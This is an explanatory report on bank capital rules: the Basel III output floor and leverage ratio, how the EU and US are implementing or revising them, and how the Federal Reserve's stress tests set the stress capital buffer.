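The leverage ratio does not use risk estimates, not even the regulator's. It requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of a bank's exposures, whether they are government bonds or risky shares, and counts some commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet. Global systemically important banks, whose failure would do the most damage internationally, must also meet an extra leverage requirement equal to half their risk-based surcharge, so a bank with a 2% surcharge needs a leverage ratio of 4%.

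The balance sheet of 1,000 from the first section needs 30 of Tier 1 capital under this rule. Under the risk-based rules, with the standard 2.5% buffer added to the 6% minimum, it needs 34 with standardized weights but would need only 27.9 with the favorable mortgage model. With that model, the leverage ratio would keep the requirement at 30, while the output floor would have no effect.

A bank bound by the leverage ratio needs the same capital for a safe loan as for a risky one of the same size. It therefore has even more reason to prefer the risky loan than a bank bound by the output floor, which still uses the regulator's risk weights. For this reason, the Committee treats the leverage ratio as a backstop to risk weights rather than a replacement for them.

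The output floor and the leverage ratio overlap. Using data from June 2025, the Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) estimates that the output floor adds 3.6% to minimum Tier 1 capital among banks that are smaller or not internationally active. A 2.6% reduction from the leverage ratio partly offsets this, because the ratio binds less often once risk-based requirements rise. After other, smaller changes, the overall increase is 0.8%.

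### The earlier floor

The Committee introduced an earlier floor with Basel II, which limited how far a bank's capital could fall below its Basel I requirement. The floor settled at 80% of that requirement. On paper, it was often stricter than the current floor. Basel I gave every home mortgage a weight of 50%, so the old floor was a weight of 40%. For the mortgage above, which has a standardized weight of 30%, the current floor is 21.75%.

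The earlier floor failed in practice. Countries interpreted the requirement differently, so it did not limit all banks in the same way. It also depended on the 1988 rules, which many banks and countries had stopped using, so a bank had to keep up obsolete calculations just to work out the floor.

The Committee revised the standardized approaches before basing the new floor on them, adding more detailed weights, especially for mortgages and commercial property. Most banks use these approaches to calculate their actual requirements, so regulators have a reason to keep them current. Any errors in the weights still carry over to the floor, including those that arise when the market changes.

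### Why 72.5%, and when it applies

Committee members agreed on 72.5% in December 2017 as a compromise between those that wanted a tighter limit and those that wanted a looser one. They did not derive it from an estimate of how much banks understate risk, and the Committee's summary of the reforms gives no calculation for it. The Committee had begun consulting on the floor's design in December 2014, according to BIS's *High-level summary of Basel III reforms*, and in March 2016 it was considering a range from 60% to 90%.

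To give banks time to adjust, the Basel Committee phased the floor in from 50%. It first planned to start in 2022, but in March 2020 it postponed every step by a year. *Transitional arrangements* also lets supervisors cap the resulting increase in RWA at 25% during the phase-in. For the bank in the example, the cap would limit RWA to 95 (1.25 times 76). If the bank's assets and estimates stayed the same, the schedule would work as follows.

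| From January 1 | Floor percentage | Floor | RWA the bank must use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 70 | 76 |
| 2024 | 55% | 77 | 77 |
| 2025 | 60% | 84 | 84 |
| 2026 | 65% | 91 | 91 |
| 2027 | 70% | 98 | 98, or 95 with the cap |
| 2028 | 72.5% | 101.5 | 101.5 |

The floor has no effect on this bank in the first year and adds only 1 in the second. Results from the early years of the phase-in therefore understate how much the full floor will limit models.

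### How many banks the floor binds

The EU began phasing in its own floor in 2025. The newest count comes from the EBA's March 2026 press release, *The European banking sector enters period of geopolitical uncertainty*, which reports that the floor bound two European banks in December 2025 and projects that it will bind 33 once it applies in full. By then, average minimum Tier 1 capital would be 4.7% higher. The projection cannot account for how banks will change their lending or their models in response.

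The most recent worldwide count comes from the trade publication Risk.net. Its article *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* used Basel Committee figures to report that the share of banks bound by the floor would rise from 6% at the end of 2021 to 24% by 2028. That projection predates the US rejection of the floor, which Wilkes (2026) says in *Europe's next chore* has left the EU with difficult decisions.

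The effect varies widely by region. An early Risk.net article, *Revised Basel output floor to bind 41% of European banks*, put the share of banks bound by the floor at 41% in Europe, 6% in the Americas and 34% in the rest of the world. The American figure is low partly because a US law, the Collins Amendment, already stopped large banks from using models to go below a standardized requirement.

In its dashboard for the second quarter of 2026, which covers 129 banks, the EBA estimated a larger effect from the floor than in earlier editions. It still projected an average CET1 ratio of 15.1% under the full rules, well above the minimum requirements.

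## Why is the output floor disputed, and what have governments done with it?

The output floor bound only two European banks at the end of 2025, so most claims about how it affects lending are still forecasts. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) estimates that the floor will raise EU banks' risk-weighted assets by €500 billion, or 8% on average, by 2033. An early Basel Committee study, covered in Risk.net's *Output floor to constrain almost half of G-Sibs*, projected that the floor would set the highest Tier 1 requirement for 46% of global systemically important banks. That forecast assumed Basel III rules were in full force, but the US now plans to leave the floor out.

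### Does the floor penalize safe loans?

Banks object that the floor makes safe lending too expensive. The Bank of England working paper *Macroeconomic dynamics of the output floor* (Acosta-Smith, Bassanin and Sabuga, 2026) shows how this could happen at a bank with two kinds of loan and a 9% capital requirement. The last two columns follow from the paper's figures.

| Loans | Modeled weight | Standardized weight | Capital per £100 if the models determine RWA | Capital per £100 if the floor binds |
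|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap between the weights | 35% | 65% | 3.15 | 4.24 |
| Narrow gap between the weights | 32% | 38% | 2.88 | 2.48 |

The bank's models rate the loans as almost equally risky, but once the floor binds, the wide-gap loans need 71% more capital than the narrow-gap ones. If the bank has £500 of wide-gap loans and £750 of narrow-gap loans, the floor raises its total capital requirement from £37.4 to £39.8, but each additional narrow-gap loan requires less capital than it would without the floor.

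Acosta-Smith and colleagues then simulated the UK economy, where mortgages have the wider gap. During an expansion, the floor slowed the growth of mortgage lending and sped up lending to companies. Total lending grew less, which they count as a benefit. Modeled risk weights tend to fall in good years, so banks can lend more when credit is already growing quickly, and the floor limits that fall. Pop and Pop (2025), in *Output floors in setting bank capital requirements*, also found that a floor works against the economic cycle.

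The UK simulation assumes that the floor is fully in force and leaves out the leverage ratio, which may already be the binding constraint on a bank with many mortgages that carry low risk weights. The floor would affect such a bank less than the simulation suggests.

In the EU, much of the complaint is about loans to companies rather than mortgages. Many European companies have no credit rating, and the standardized weight for an unrated company is normally 100%, even if its bank considers it safe. The floor therefore raises required capital for different loans in different countries, depending on where the standardized weights most exceed the banks' own estimates. Pop and Pop tested one remedy in a simulation of small-business loans, replacing the standardized weights with more detailed ones based on a grading system like those some national central banks use to rate companies. This reduced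 the floor's effect on required capital without relying on the banks' own models for the extra detail.

The objection also depends on the models being right about which loans are safe. The German company loans that banks rated safest defaulted far more often than predicted, so extra capital for them corrects an underestimate of risk rather than penalizing safe lending. The objection is stronger for mortgages, because a bank has enough defaults to test its estimates of default probability. But *Do not blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) reports that banks' average risk weights for mortgages ranged from 5% to 80% in a later Basel Committee study, though some of that range reflects real differences between borrowers.

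Arnal and Lannoo, who defend the floor for the think tank CEPS, reply that the extra capital EU banks would have to find is small for the sector as a whole. They add that there is no evidence that capital requirements have held back lending in the euro area. This is a fair answer to the claim that the floor will leave the economy short of credit. It applies less to a bank that specializes in low-risk mortgages, because the floor could raise that bank's requirements far more than the average.

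### Does it weaken the reason to build good models?

A bank at the floor saves no capital by improving its models, so it may spend less on them. Arnal and Lannoo accept part of this argument, saying that internal models, unlike the standardized approach, give banks a reason to develop sound risk measurement. Nobody can yet tell from European data how much of banks' effort depended on the capital savings rather than on commercial needs.

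A related objection is that supervisors have already repaired the models. *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reported this view from a deputy at the French supervisor, the ACPR, who pointed to the ECB's Targeted Review of Internal Models and to later repairs of credit-risk models. By the time the review ended in 2021, it had produced over 5,000 findings and raised banks' RWA by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models it covered. This increase was measured, unlike the floor's, and is more than half of what Walker's article forecast for the floor.

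The same figure is also evidence of how far approved models had fallen short of the rules. Arnal and Lannoo argue that material differences between banks remained after the review, though they give no number. Better models would also reduce the extra capital the floor requires, because higher modeled totals leave it a smaller gap to close. If the repairs worked as well as the French deputy believes, understated risk should rarely cause the floor to bind. It could still bind where the standardized weights are too high.

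### Does it favor riskier loans?

A bank bound by the floor has an incentive to lend to riskier borrowers within each standardized class, but the European floor is too new for anyone to have measured how banks respond.

The US offers some indirect evidence, because its largest banks have long had to meet a standardized requirement. *Basel Endgame* (2025), by the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz and the law professor Jeremy Kress, reports that the average leverage ratio of the eight largest US banks fell from a peak of 9% in 2016 to about 7% in 2023, while risk-weighted capital ratios at large banks did not fall. The banks were therefore reporting less risk per dollar of assets. Kress and his co-authors suspect that the banks learned to exploit the risk weights.

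The banks could also have bought safer assets. They took on large amounts of default-free assets during the pandemic, but most of the gap had opened before then, so that shift explains little of it. Still, the two ratios come from somewhat different groups of banks, and neither shows whether borrowers within a class became riskier. The comparison gives some reason to worry about fixed weights, but it doesn't measure how much harm they do.

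More detailed classes would reduce the incentive but require more information about each borrower. The EU and the US have both turned to the banks' own ratings for that information.

### Would a higher requirement be simpler?

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz made a different criticism soon after the Basel Committee agreed on the floor. In *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* (2018), a post on their blog Money and Banking, they argued that the floor adds complexity without a clear benefit. Regulators already had the leverage ratio and stress tests to guard against poor risk estimates. If banks still had too little capital, the economists thought it would be better to raise the risk-based requirement itself. They pointed to Sweden, where the supervisor had set CET1 requirements of 19.2% to 23.9% for the four largest banks.

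Cecchetti and Schoenholtz also doubted that the floor would work only as a backstop. In an earlier Basel Committee comparison, banks' average risk weights for loans to large companies ranged from 25% to 61%. If the standardized weight were 61%, the floor would be 44%, only slightly below the median of 46.5%. The floor would then bind for many banks, and they took frequent binding as a sign that the basic requirement was too low.

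A higher capital requirement would make banks safer on average, but it would not correct for one bank understating its risk relative to another. A bank whose model halves its risk-weighted assets (RWA) would still need half as much capital as an identical bank with an accurate model. It would also gain more from understating risk, because cutting RWA by 100 lowers required capital by 8 when the requirement is 8%, and by 20 when it is 20%.

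Cecchetti and Schoenholtz proposed that banks regularly report risk estimates for hypothetical portfolios, so that supervisors could look for deliberate understatement by investigating banks with unusually low figures. The EBA's yearly comparisons already do much of this, but they cannot expose an understatement that most banks share.

The complaint about complexity remains, because a bank with approved models must maintain two full sets of calculations. Arnal and Lannoo propose two changes that would not require a lower floor. They would simplify reporting forms to reduce the work, and they want supervisors to check for double counting, which can arise when a supervisor has already told a bank to hold extra capital because of doubts about its models.

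### The US: dropping the models instead

The US has had a stricter floor than Basel's for years. The Collins Amendment, Section 171 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, makes the capital requirements that apply to banks generally a minimum for the largest banks. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026) explains that the largest banks calculate their capital ratios both with standardized weights and with their own models, and must meet the stricter result. In effect, the floor is 100% of the standardized figure rather than Basel's 72.5%, although the US standardized figure leaves out operational risk.

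The law firm Debevoise (2026) reproduced the regulators' estimates for the nine largest and most internationally active US banks. The amounts are RWA in billions of dollars as of June 2025. The components do not add up exactly to the totals.

| | Current, standardized | Current, with models | Proposal of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 7,235 | 4,890 | 6,165 |
| Operational risk | none | 1,745 | 927 |
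| Losses on derivatives when a counterparty's credit worsens | none | 280 | 207 |
| Market risk | 453 | 453 | 546 |
| Total | 7,673 | 7,362 | 7,820 |

The models cut RWA for credit risk by about a third but made almost no difference to the capital the banks had to hold. Including buffers, their CET1 requirement would be $764 billion under the model-based calculation and $858 billion under the standardized one. When each bank meets the stricter of its two results, the total is $860 billion, so the standardized calculation determined nearly all of the requirement.

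In July 2023 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC proposed to drop the models for credit and operational risk. FedFin, a consulting firm and a critic of the plan, described the result as a stack of overlapping safeguards. Large banks would have had to meet the higher of an old and a new standardized requirement, as well as a separate output floor. FedFin asked why the regulators did not simply choose the standardized weights they thought sufficient. Debevoise suggests that the regulators may have kept the old calculation to comply with the Collins Amendment.

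The fight over the proposal was mainly about how much capital it would require. Fortune (2024) put the increase at 16% to 25% for banks with more than $750 billion in assets, and reported that opponents were paying for advertisements with the slogan "Stop Basel Endgame". The proposal also set some risk weights, including those for mortgages, above the Basel level. By mid-2024 the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, and its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, had promised Congress that the regulators would essentially start over. Kress and his co-authors blame the banking industry's opposition for the failure of the original plan. They think the regulators made it easier to attack by combining two decisions, whether to follow the Basel rules and whether to raise capital. The regulators could have adopted the rules and lowered other requirements to keep total required capital unchanged.

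The regulators withdrew the 2023 plan and published a new one on March 19, 2026. Under the new plan, the largest banks would make a single calculation, using standardized approaches for credit and operational risk. They could still use internal models for market risk, and there would be no general output floor.

Leaving out the floor matters less than it may seem. The Basel standards let a country omit it if the country permits only standardized approaches, because there is then no modeled figure to limit. The US does not fully meet that condition because it would allow models for market risk, but market risk accounts for only about 7% of the nine banks' RWA under the proposal. Even if their models reduced it to zero, their combined total would be about 93% of the standardized figure, far above the 72.5% floor. The Basel floor could bind only for a bank with more than 27.5% of its standardized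 total in market risk.

Arnal and Lannoo are more concerned about the market-risk rules themselves. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could in some cases use the standardized figure when it is lower than the modeled one. The regulator's figure would then cap the requirement instead of setting a minimum for it. This could give a real advantage to banks that concentrate on trading.

The new credit-risk rules would also let banks use their own judgment again. A loan to a company would have a weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank's internal rating system classed the company as investment grade, or unlikely to default. With a capital requirement of 8%, the capital needed for a loan of 100 would fall from 8 to 5.2. The 2023 plan had limited the lower weight to certain publicly listed companies. Banks would have to update the ratings at least once a year, use them in important business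 decisions and have the system independently validated. Supervisors already set similar conditions for internal models, and without a floor, only such checks would limit how generously a bank rates its borrowers.

On its own, the new calculation would raise the CET1 requirements of the largest banks by an estimated 1.4%. The regulators also proposed a lower surcharge for the most systemically important banks, which would turn the increase into a 2.4% decrease. Planned changes to the stress tests would bring the total decrease to 4.8%. The decrease comes from the surcharge and stress test changes, not from leaving out the floor.

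The Fed's board voted 6–1 to publish the proposals, with Barr dissenting (ABA Banking Journal, *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements*, 2026). Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected the Fed to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026). Banks were still asking for further concessions. *Lazít a Fed* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the example of a proposed charge on unused credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time. Banks hold no capital against these lines now and say the charge could make them offer fewer credit cards. Regulators reply that a bank might not cancel the lines in a crisis. Bank executives and lawyers no longer expected major changes to the final text.

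### The EU: the full percentage with exceptions

The EU has put the 72.5% floor into law but is introducing it two years later than the Basel schedule. The UK will start later than the EU but reach the full percentage in the same year.

| From January 1 | Basel schedule | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 60% | 50% | none |
| 2026 | 65% | 55% | none |
| 2027 | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| 2028 | 72.5% | 65% | rising |
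| 2029 | 72.5% | 70% | rising |
| 2030 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

Banks had argued for a much weaker version. The European Banking Federation's *Memorandum Transposition of output floor in EU law* (2021) argued on legal grounds for "parallel stacks", in which the floor would apply only to the minimum requirements in the Basel standards and not to the extra capital that European authorities demand. The bank in the Basel Committee's example has a modeled total of 76 and a floor of 101.5. Suppose its capital requirement is 16%, of which 10.5 percentage points come from Basel. Under parallel stacks, it would need the larger of 12.2 (16% of 76) and 10.7 (10.5% of 101.5), so the floor would have no effect. The EU instead applies the whole 16% to the floored total, which gives 16.2.

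The EU went further than Basel in one respect, by applying its floor to individual banks within a group as well as to the group as a whole. A group can offset low estimates at its mortgage bank with higher ones elsewhere, but the mortgage bank must still meet the floor on its own. Countries may waive the bank-level requirement for banks whose parent company is in the same country and applies the floor to the whole group.

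The EU also lowered the standardized figure that the floor uses for some loans. Until the end of 2032, a loan to an unrated company counts at 65% instead of 100% if the bank estimates the borrower's PD at no more than 0.5%. For a loan of 100 at a bank bound by the full floor, this lowers the capital required from 5.8 to 3.8. Member countries may also allow lower weights for certain mortgages. The EU can extend these arrangements by up to four years, so some could last until the end of 2036.

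The temporary relief for companies reduces the capital charge on safe borrowers, but it also makes the standardized figure depend on the banks' own estimates, which the floor is supposed to limit. A bank that lowers a borrower's estimated probability of default (PD) from 0.6% to 0.5% can cut the capital that the floor requires for the loan by 35%, so the relief restores part of the incentive to understate risk that the floor removes. The German loans whose risk banks understated most had reported PDs of 0.5% or less.

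In 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, asked whether it should extend these exceptions, make them permanent, apply the floor only to whole groups or change the 72.5% itself. Arnal and Lannoo summarize the banking industry's answers. The European Banking Federation supported extending the exceptions, applying the floor only to whole groups and making it more sensitive to risk, but gave less weight to lowering the 72.5%. Both the Federation and AFME, which represents firms in Europe's wholesale financial markets, wanted to build the exceptions into the standardized approach. That would also lower requirements for banks that do not use models.

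The Commission published its report on the competitiveness of EU banks on July 17. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Unveils Reform Agenda For EU Bank Competitiveness*, the Commission promises proposals on loans to unrated companies, real-estate loans and loans to companies whose main assets are intellectual property. The Commission could also exempt smaller banks that do not operate across borders. It plans to publish draft legislation in the first quarter of 2027.

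Maria Luis Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services, played down the idea of abolishing the floor and hinted at more temporary changes. In an interview in The Business Times' *Europe seeking ‘balance’ in review of capital rule ditched by US*, she said the floor was particularly hard on Europe because its companies rely heavily on banks. She wanted to balance the companies' short-term needs against the longer-term aim of reducing that reliance. Permanent relief for unrated companies could work against that aim by making bank loans cheaper relative to other funding.

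Supervisors disagree about how much to relax the floor. The ECB's supervisory arm supports it. *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, October 2026) reported that supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands were resisting the French push for permanent relief. *Rewriting the output floor* (Risk.net, November 2026) found that making the temporary relief permanent would reduce requirements the most by 2033 of the options it compared. Changes to the treatment of market risk would help some banks and hurt others. As of early December, the existing law still applied, and the floor was due to rise to 60% in January.

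### How lobbying and competition have changed the floor

Lowering the standardized weights can weaken a floor without changing its percentage. In the Basel Committee's example, cutting the percentage from 72.5% to 65% would reduce the floor from 101.5 to 91, and lowering the weights by about 10% on average would have the same effect. Cutting the percentage is a visible break with an international agreement, while a lower weight for unrated companies looks like a technical correction, and may be one. Arnal and Lannoo warn that many such changes, each individually justified, could slowly erode the floor. They suggest rejecting any change that undermines the floor's purpose, and granting only temporary relief where there is proof of a problem in a particular market.

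Banks that benefit from temporary relief will oppose ending it. The EU meant its exceptions to help banks adjust, but within two years of their introduction, one of the main demands was to extend them or make them permanent.

Competition between countries adds to the pressure, because no country wants stricter rules than its rivals and the Basel Committee can only criticize countries that depart from its standards. Kress and his co-authors report that the Bank of England and the ECB cited American inaction when they delayed parts of Basel III. In June 2026 the Commission softened the EU's new market-risk rules for three years, having already used up the two years of delay that the law allowed. *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the Commission cited delays in other major jurisdictions. Asked whether changing the floor would damage Europe's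 standing, Albuquerque replied, "I would not focus too much on the element of how good we look."

The American example is weaker support for relaxing the EU floor than it appears, because the US plans to drop the floor along with most of the models it would limit, while European banks want to keep their models. Arnal and Lannoo cite an ECB estimate that the largest EU banks would have faced higher requirements under the existing US rules than under the EU's, but they caution that the ECB disclosed few details of its method. American limits on internal models accounted for part of the difference.

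The floors that have lasted so far are written into legislation. The Collins Amendment remained in force while the regulators' 2023 proposal collapsed. In the EU, the Commission cannot change the 72.5% floor without the agreement of Parliament and the member states' governments. But American banks have been subject to their floor for years, while many of the European banks that would gain most from weakening theirs have not yet been affected by it.

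## How does a supervisor test banks with its own models?

A stress test projects how much capital a bank would lose in a severe recession. It deals mainly with the numerator of the capital ratio, while the output floor applies only to the denominator, risk-weighted assets. In the US, the Federal Reserve (the Fed) makes this projection with its own models, and the result sets part of each large bank's capital requirement. Banks with at least $100 billion in assets take part, the biggest every year and most of the others every two years. The 2026 test covered 32 banks.

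### The scenario

The Fed begins each test by inventing a recession. It first chooses a path for unemployment, then picks values for the other variables that fit the pattern of US recessions since the Second World War. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the last two scenarios in its report on the 2026 results.

| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% (up 5.9 points) | 10% (up 5.5 points) |
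| Economic output | −7.8% | −4.6% |
| House prices | −33% | −30% |
| Commercial property prices | −30% | −39% |
| Share prices | −50% | −58% |
| Lowest yield on ten-year government bonds | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The Fed normally assumes that unemployment will peak at 10% or higher, so the assumed recession is deeper when the economy starts out healthy. This counteracts the tendency of risk estimates to fall in good years. If a test takes place during a downturn, the Fed can assume a smaller rise in unemployment.

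Banks with large trading businesses face two further shocks. In the global market shock, many prices and interest rates change suddenly, and the Federal Reserve calculates how this would affect the positions a bank held on a particular date. In the other shock, the bank's largest trading counterparty defaults. The Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that losses from both shocks fall in the first quarter of the projection because markets can collapse quickly and at any time. The losses therefore reduce the bank's capital ratio in every quarter that follows.

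The scenario affects how much capital banks need, even though it is not a forecast. The assumed fall in commercial property prices grew from 30% to 39% between the two tests, so a bank with the same property loans in both years could have larger projected losses in the second.

### What banks must file

The Fed's models need data that only the banks have. Each bank files a set of monthly, quarterly and annual reports called the FR Y-14. The monthly reports describe individual mortgages and credit card accounts. The quarterly ones cover securities, trading positions and larger loans to companies.

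The Fed therefore has much of the loan-by-loan detail that a table of risk weights leaves out, though not everything the bank knows. Most of this data is easier to verify than a probability of default, because an examiner can check a reported balance or a missed payment against the bank's records.

A bank might still gain by leaving out data on its worst loans. To discourage this, the Fed fills serious gaps with unfavorable figures, such as a loss rate near the high end of other banks' rates. If a portfolio is too small to matter, the bank may skip the detail, and the Fed assigns a median loss rate. This use of the median probably explains why at least eight banks in the 2026 test, including PNC and HSBC, had the same projected loss rate on credit cards, 17.4%.

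### From a mortgage to a projected loss

The Fed combines 21 component models, which cover credit losses, losses on trading and other assets held at market value, income and expenses, and the final calculation of capital. The model for ordinary home mortgages uses the same three quantities as the IRB approach. For each quarter:

projected loss = probability of default × share of the balance lost × balance at default

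The Fed, however, estimates these quantities itself. The bank's filing provides some of the inputs, such as the borrower's credit score, the value of the home and whether the borrower is behind on payments. The rest come from the scenario, mainly unemployment, house prices and interest rates. The Fed uses past loans to estimate how strongly each input affects defaults and losses, then applies the same equations to every bank.

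The example below treats the nine quarters as a single step for two mortgages of 100 each. The 30% fall in house prices comes from the 2026 scenario. The default rates are invented, as is the assumption that selling a repossessed home costs 10% of its value.

| Step | Home worth 125 | Home worth 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Home value after a 30% fall | 87.5 | 140 |
| Left after selling costs | 78.75 | 126 |
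| Loss if the borrower defaults | 21.25 | 0 |
| Chance of default over nine quarters | 7% | 3% |
| Projected loss | 1.49 | 0 |

Without the fall in house prices, the bank would lose nothing on either loan, because even the cheaper home would sell for 112.5 after costs. A model the bank built on years of rising prices could therefore show almost no losses. If the bank expected only 3% of the first group to default, it would estimate a loss of 0.64, but the Fed would still use 1.49.

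In the 2026 test, the projected loss on first mortgages was 1.5% of balances across all banks, 0.9% at Ally, and 2.8% at the US business of the Canadian bank RBC. Credit cards had a loss rate of 17.1% and made up $203 billion of the $708 billion in total losses, the most of any type of loan.

### From losses to a path of capital

Banks also earn money during a recession, so the Fed projects their interest income and fees, then subtracts projected losses and expenses, including the cost of fraud and lawsuits. The totals for the 32 banks over nine quarters were as follows.

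| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Net interest income | 1,270 |
| Other income | 995 |
| Expenses | −1,546 |
| Income before losses | 719 |
| Provisions for loan losses | −635 |
| Trading and counterparty losses | −37 |
| Other losses | −46 |
| Income before tax | 1 |

Errors in projected income can matter as much as errors in projected losses. If the Fed overestimated income before losses by 10%, the error would be $72 billion, almost twice the projected trading losses. Income also helps explain why the 2026 test was milder for banks than the 2025 test, even though loan losses were higher. Banks had earned more interest in 2025, so the Fed's models projected higher interest income during the imagined recession.

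The banks roughly broke even over the whole period, but the losses came sooner than the income. Their combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.8% at the end of 2025 to 11.2% in the fourth quarter of the projection, a loss of about $200 billion in capital. By the ninth quarter the ratio had recovered to 12.7%. The Fed judges banks by their lowest ratio, since a bank that runs out of capital in the first year can't count on income from the second.

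The paths differ a great deal between banks. Goldman Sachs fell from 14.3% to 11.4% and then rose to 16.5% by the end, while First Citizens fell from 11.2% to 6.7% and ended at that level.

The Fed assumes that each bank's assets stay roughly constant throughout the projection. Otherwise a bank could improve its projected capital ratio by cutting its lending, which the Fed wants to prevent in a real recession. The Fed also calculates risk-weighted assets with the standardized approach, so the banks' internal models do not affect the denominator of the ratio either.

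### How independent the projections are

The Fed lists seven principles for its models, and the first is that projections should be independent of the banks' own. The others are that they should be forward-looking, comparable across banks, simple where possible, stable, conservative, and able to capture severe stress. The Fed uses banks' data but avoids using their models or estimates as far as possible.

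The Federal Reserve's test still depends partly on the banks' own estimates. According to descriptions of the Federal Reserve's credit model, it uses the bank's internal rating of the borrower for loans to companies without publicly traded shares. A bank that rates such a company too favorably can therefore lower the projected loss, although the Federal Reserve decides how much worse loans with that rating would perform in the recession. For trading positions, banks submit their own calculations of how much they would gain or lose from a given market move. The Federal Reserve also uses banks' internal ratings of foreign governments to decide which governments are safe enough to leave out of the counterparty shock. If the banks disagree, it takes the median rating, which limits any one bank's influence.

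Independence and simplicity also reduce accuracy. The Fed acknowledges that its models do not capture every difference between banks. If a bank is unusually good at recovering money from late payers, a model based on the average experience of many banks will overstate its losses. The Fed has added detail in some cases. For example, it adjusts for card lenders that share losses with a partner, such as a retailer, and in 2026 it extended this adjustment to contracts that share profits. Each refinement makes the projection more accurate for some banks but makes the system harder to understand.

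A bank that thinks its result is wrong can ask the Fed to reconsider. Morgan Stanley did so in 2025, and the Fed agreed to recalculate the bank's requirement. Two of the model changes for 2026 followed from that decision, including a lower assumed loss on defaulted loans that banks hold at market value. The changes applied to every bank with such loans. Banks can therefore still try to lower the figures when the Fed replaces their estimates with its own, but they have to persuade the Fed to change its model instead of changing theirs.

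For years, the Fed kept its models largely secret. According to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, a 2024 lawsuit prompted the Fed to propose disclosing them. The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized its disclosure rules in September 2026.

### The stress capital buffer

Since 2020 the Fed has used each bank's result to set its stress capital buffer (SCB):

SCB = max(2.5%, C₀ − C_min + D)

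C₀ is the bank's CET1 ratio at the start of the test, C_min is the lowest ratio in the projection, and D is four quarters of planned dividends on common shares, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The formula adds D because the projection assumes that the bank pays no common dividends.

Suppose a bank's ratio is projected to fall from 13.0% to 10.2%, and its planned dividends equal 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is 13.0 − 10.2 + 0.6, or 3.4%. With the 4.5% minimum, it needs a CET1 ratio of 7.9%. If it had exactly 7.9% when the recession began, the projected losses would lower its ratio to 5.1%, and a year of dividends would lower it to 4.5%. The buffer is therefore large enough to keep a bank from falling below the minimum during the scenario, if the projection is right.

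The buffer depends on how far the ratio falls, not on where it starts. If the same bank started at 15.0% and fell to 12.2%, its buffer would still be 3.4%. The bank can lower its buffer requirement by holding safer assets or planning smaller dividends, but reporting a more optimistic forecast would not lower it. If the bank's capital later falls into the buffer range, it faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

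The most systemically important banks must also add their surcharge. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists a 3.4% buffer for Goldman Sachs, the same as the hypothetical bank's, and a 3.5% surcharge. With the 4.5% minimum, its total requirement is 11.4%. Regulators can add a countercyclical buffer to this total when credit grows too fast.

The stress test affects the requirements of only some of the banks it covers. Of the 33 banks in the Fed's list, 14 have the minimum buffer of 2.5%, including two that have not yet received a buffer based on a test. At the other extreme, Deutsche Bank's main US business has a buffer of 11.5%. The test matters most for banks whose losses are large relative to their income.

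First Citizens is one of the two banks without a buffer based on a test. Its ratio fell by 4.5 points in the 2026 projection, which would normally give it a buffer of at least 4.5%. But the Fed had voted in February 2026 to leave all buffers unchanged until 2027 while it considered comments on its models, so First Citizens kept the minimum. Future buffers should vary less from year to year because the Fed has decided to average the results of two tests (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

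The buffer also helps explain why internal models have saved the largest US banks so little capital. It applies only to the requirement based on standardized RWA, while the modeled calculation uses a fixed 2.5% instead. The regulators estimated that the CET1 requirement for the nine largest banks was about 11.2% of standardized RWA but 10.4% of modeled RWA. More than half of the $94 billion difference between the two requirements came from the higher percentage rather than from standardized RWA being larger.

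### What company-run tests are for

Large US banks must still run stress tests of their own, using the Fed's scenario. The results do not enter the SCB formula, but supervisors use them to judge whether a bank understands its risks and plans its capital sensibly, and to find dangers that the Fed's models might miss. A bank may know, for example, that many of its borrowers depend on the same employer.

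Keeping these tests out of the formula helps supervisors because a bank then gains no immediate capital saving from projecting low losses, so it has less reason to distort its forecast. It still has some incentive to project low losses, because it wants to look strong to investors and supervisors.

### The 2009 test

The Fed began with banks' own estimates. In early 2009, when investors were unsure which banks could survive the financial crisis, US supervisors tested the 19 largest over a two-year horizon. Each bank projected its losses in two scenarios. Supervisors gave the banks ranges of likely loss rates, required evidence for projections outside those ranges, and adjusted the results using their own analysis and comparisons between banks. In May they announced that losses in the worse scenario could reach about $600 billion and that ten banks needed a combined $75 billion in additional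 capital. The Treasury had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it from investors, so supervisors could publish a shortfall without leaving the bank to fail. Congress made supervisory stress tests a permanent requirement in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and over the next few years the Fed built models to replace the banks' projections.

### Europe: banks project and supervisors challenge

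The EU's main stress test, normally held every two years, still resembles the 2009 approach. The EBA sets a common method, and banks use their own models to project their losses over three years in a prescribed scenario. The method restricts banks' choices, for example by requiring them to assume that their balance sheets stay the same size and by limiting how favorable some projections can be.

The ECB then compares the submissions of the banks it supervises with the results of its own models and with the submissions of similar banks. If a bank's projected losses look too low, the ECB asks it to revise them or justify the difference. Suppose a bank projects mortgage losses of 0.8% and the ECB's model gives 1.5%. The bank might show that most of its borrowers have government guarantees, which a single supervisory model might have missed. In that case, 0.8% could be right.

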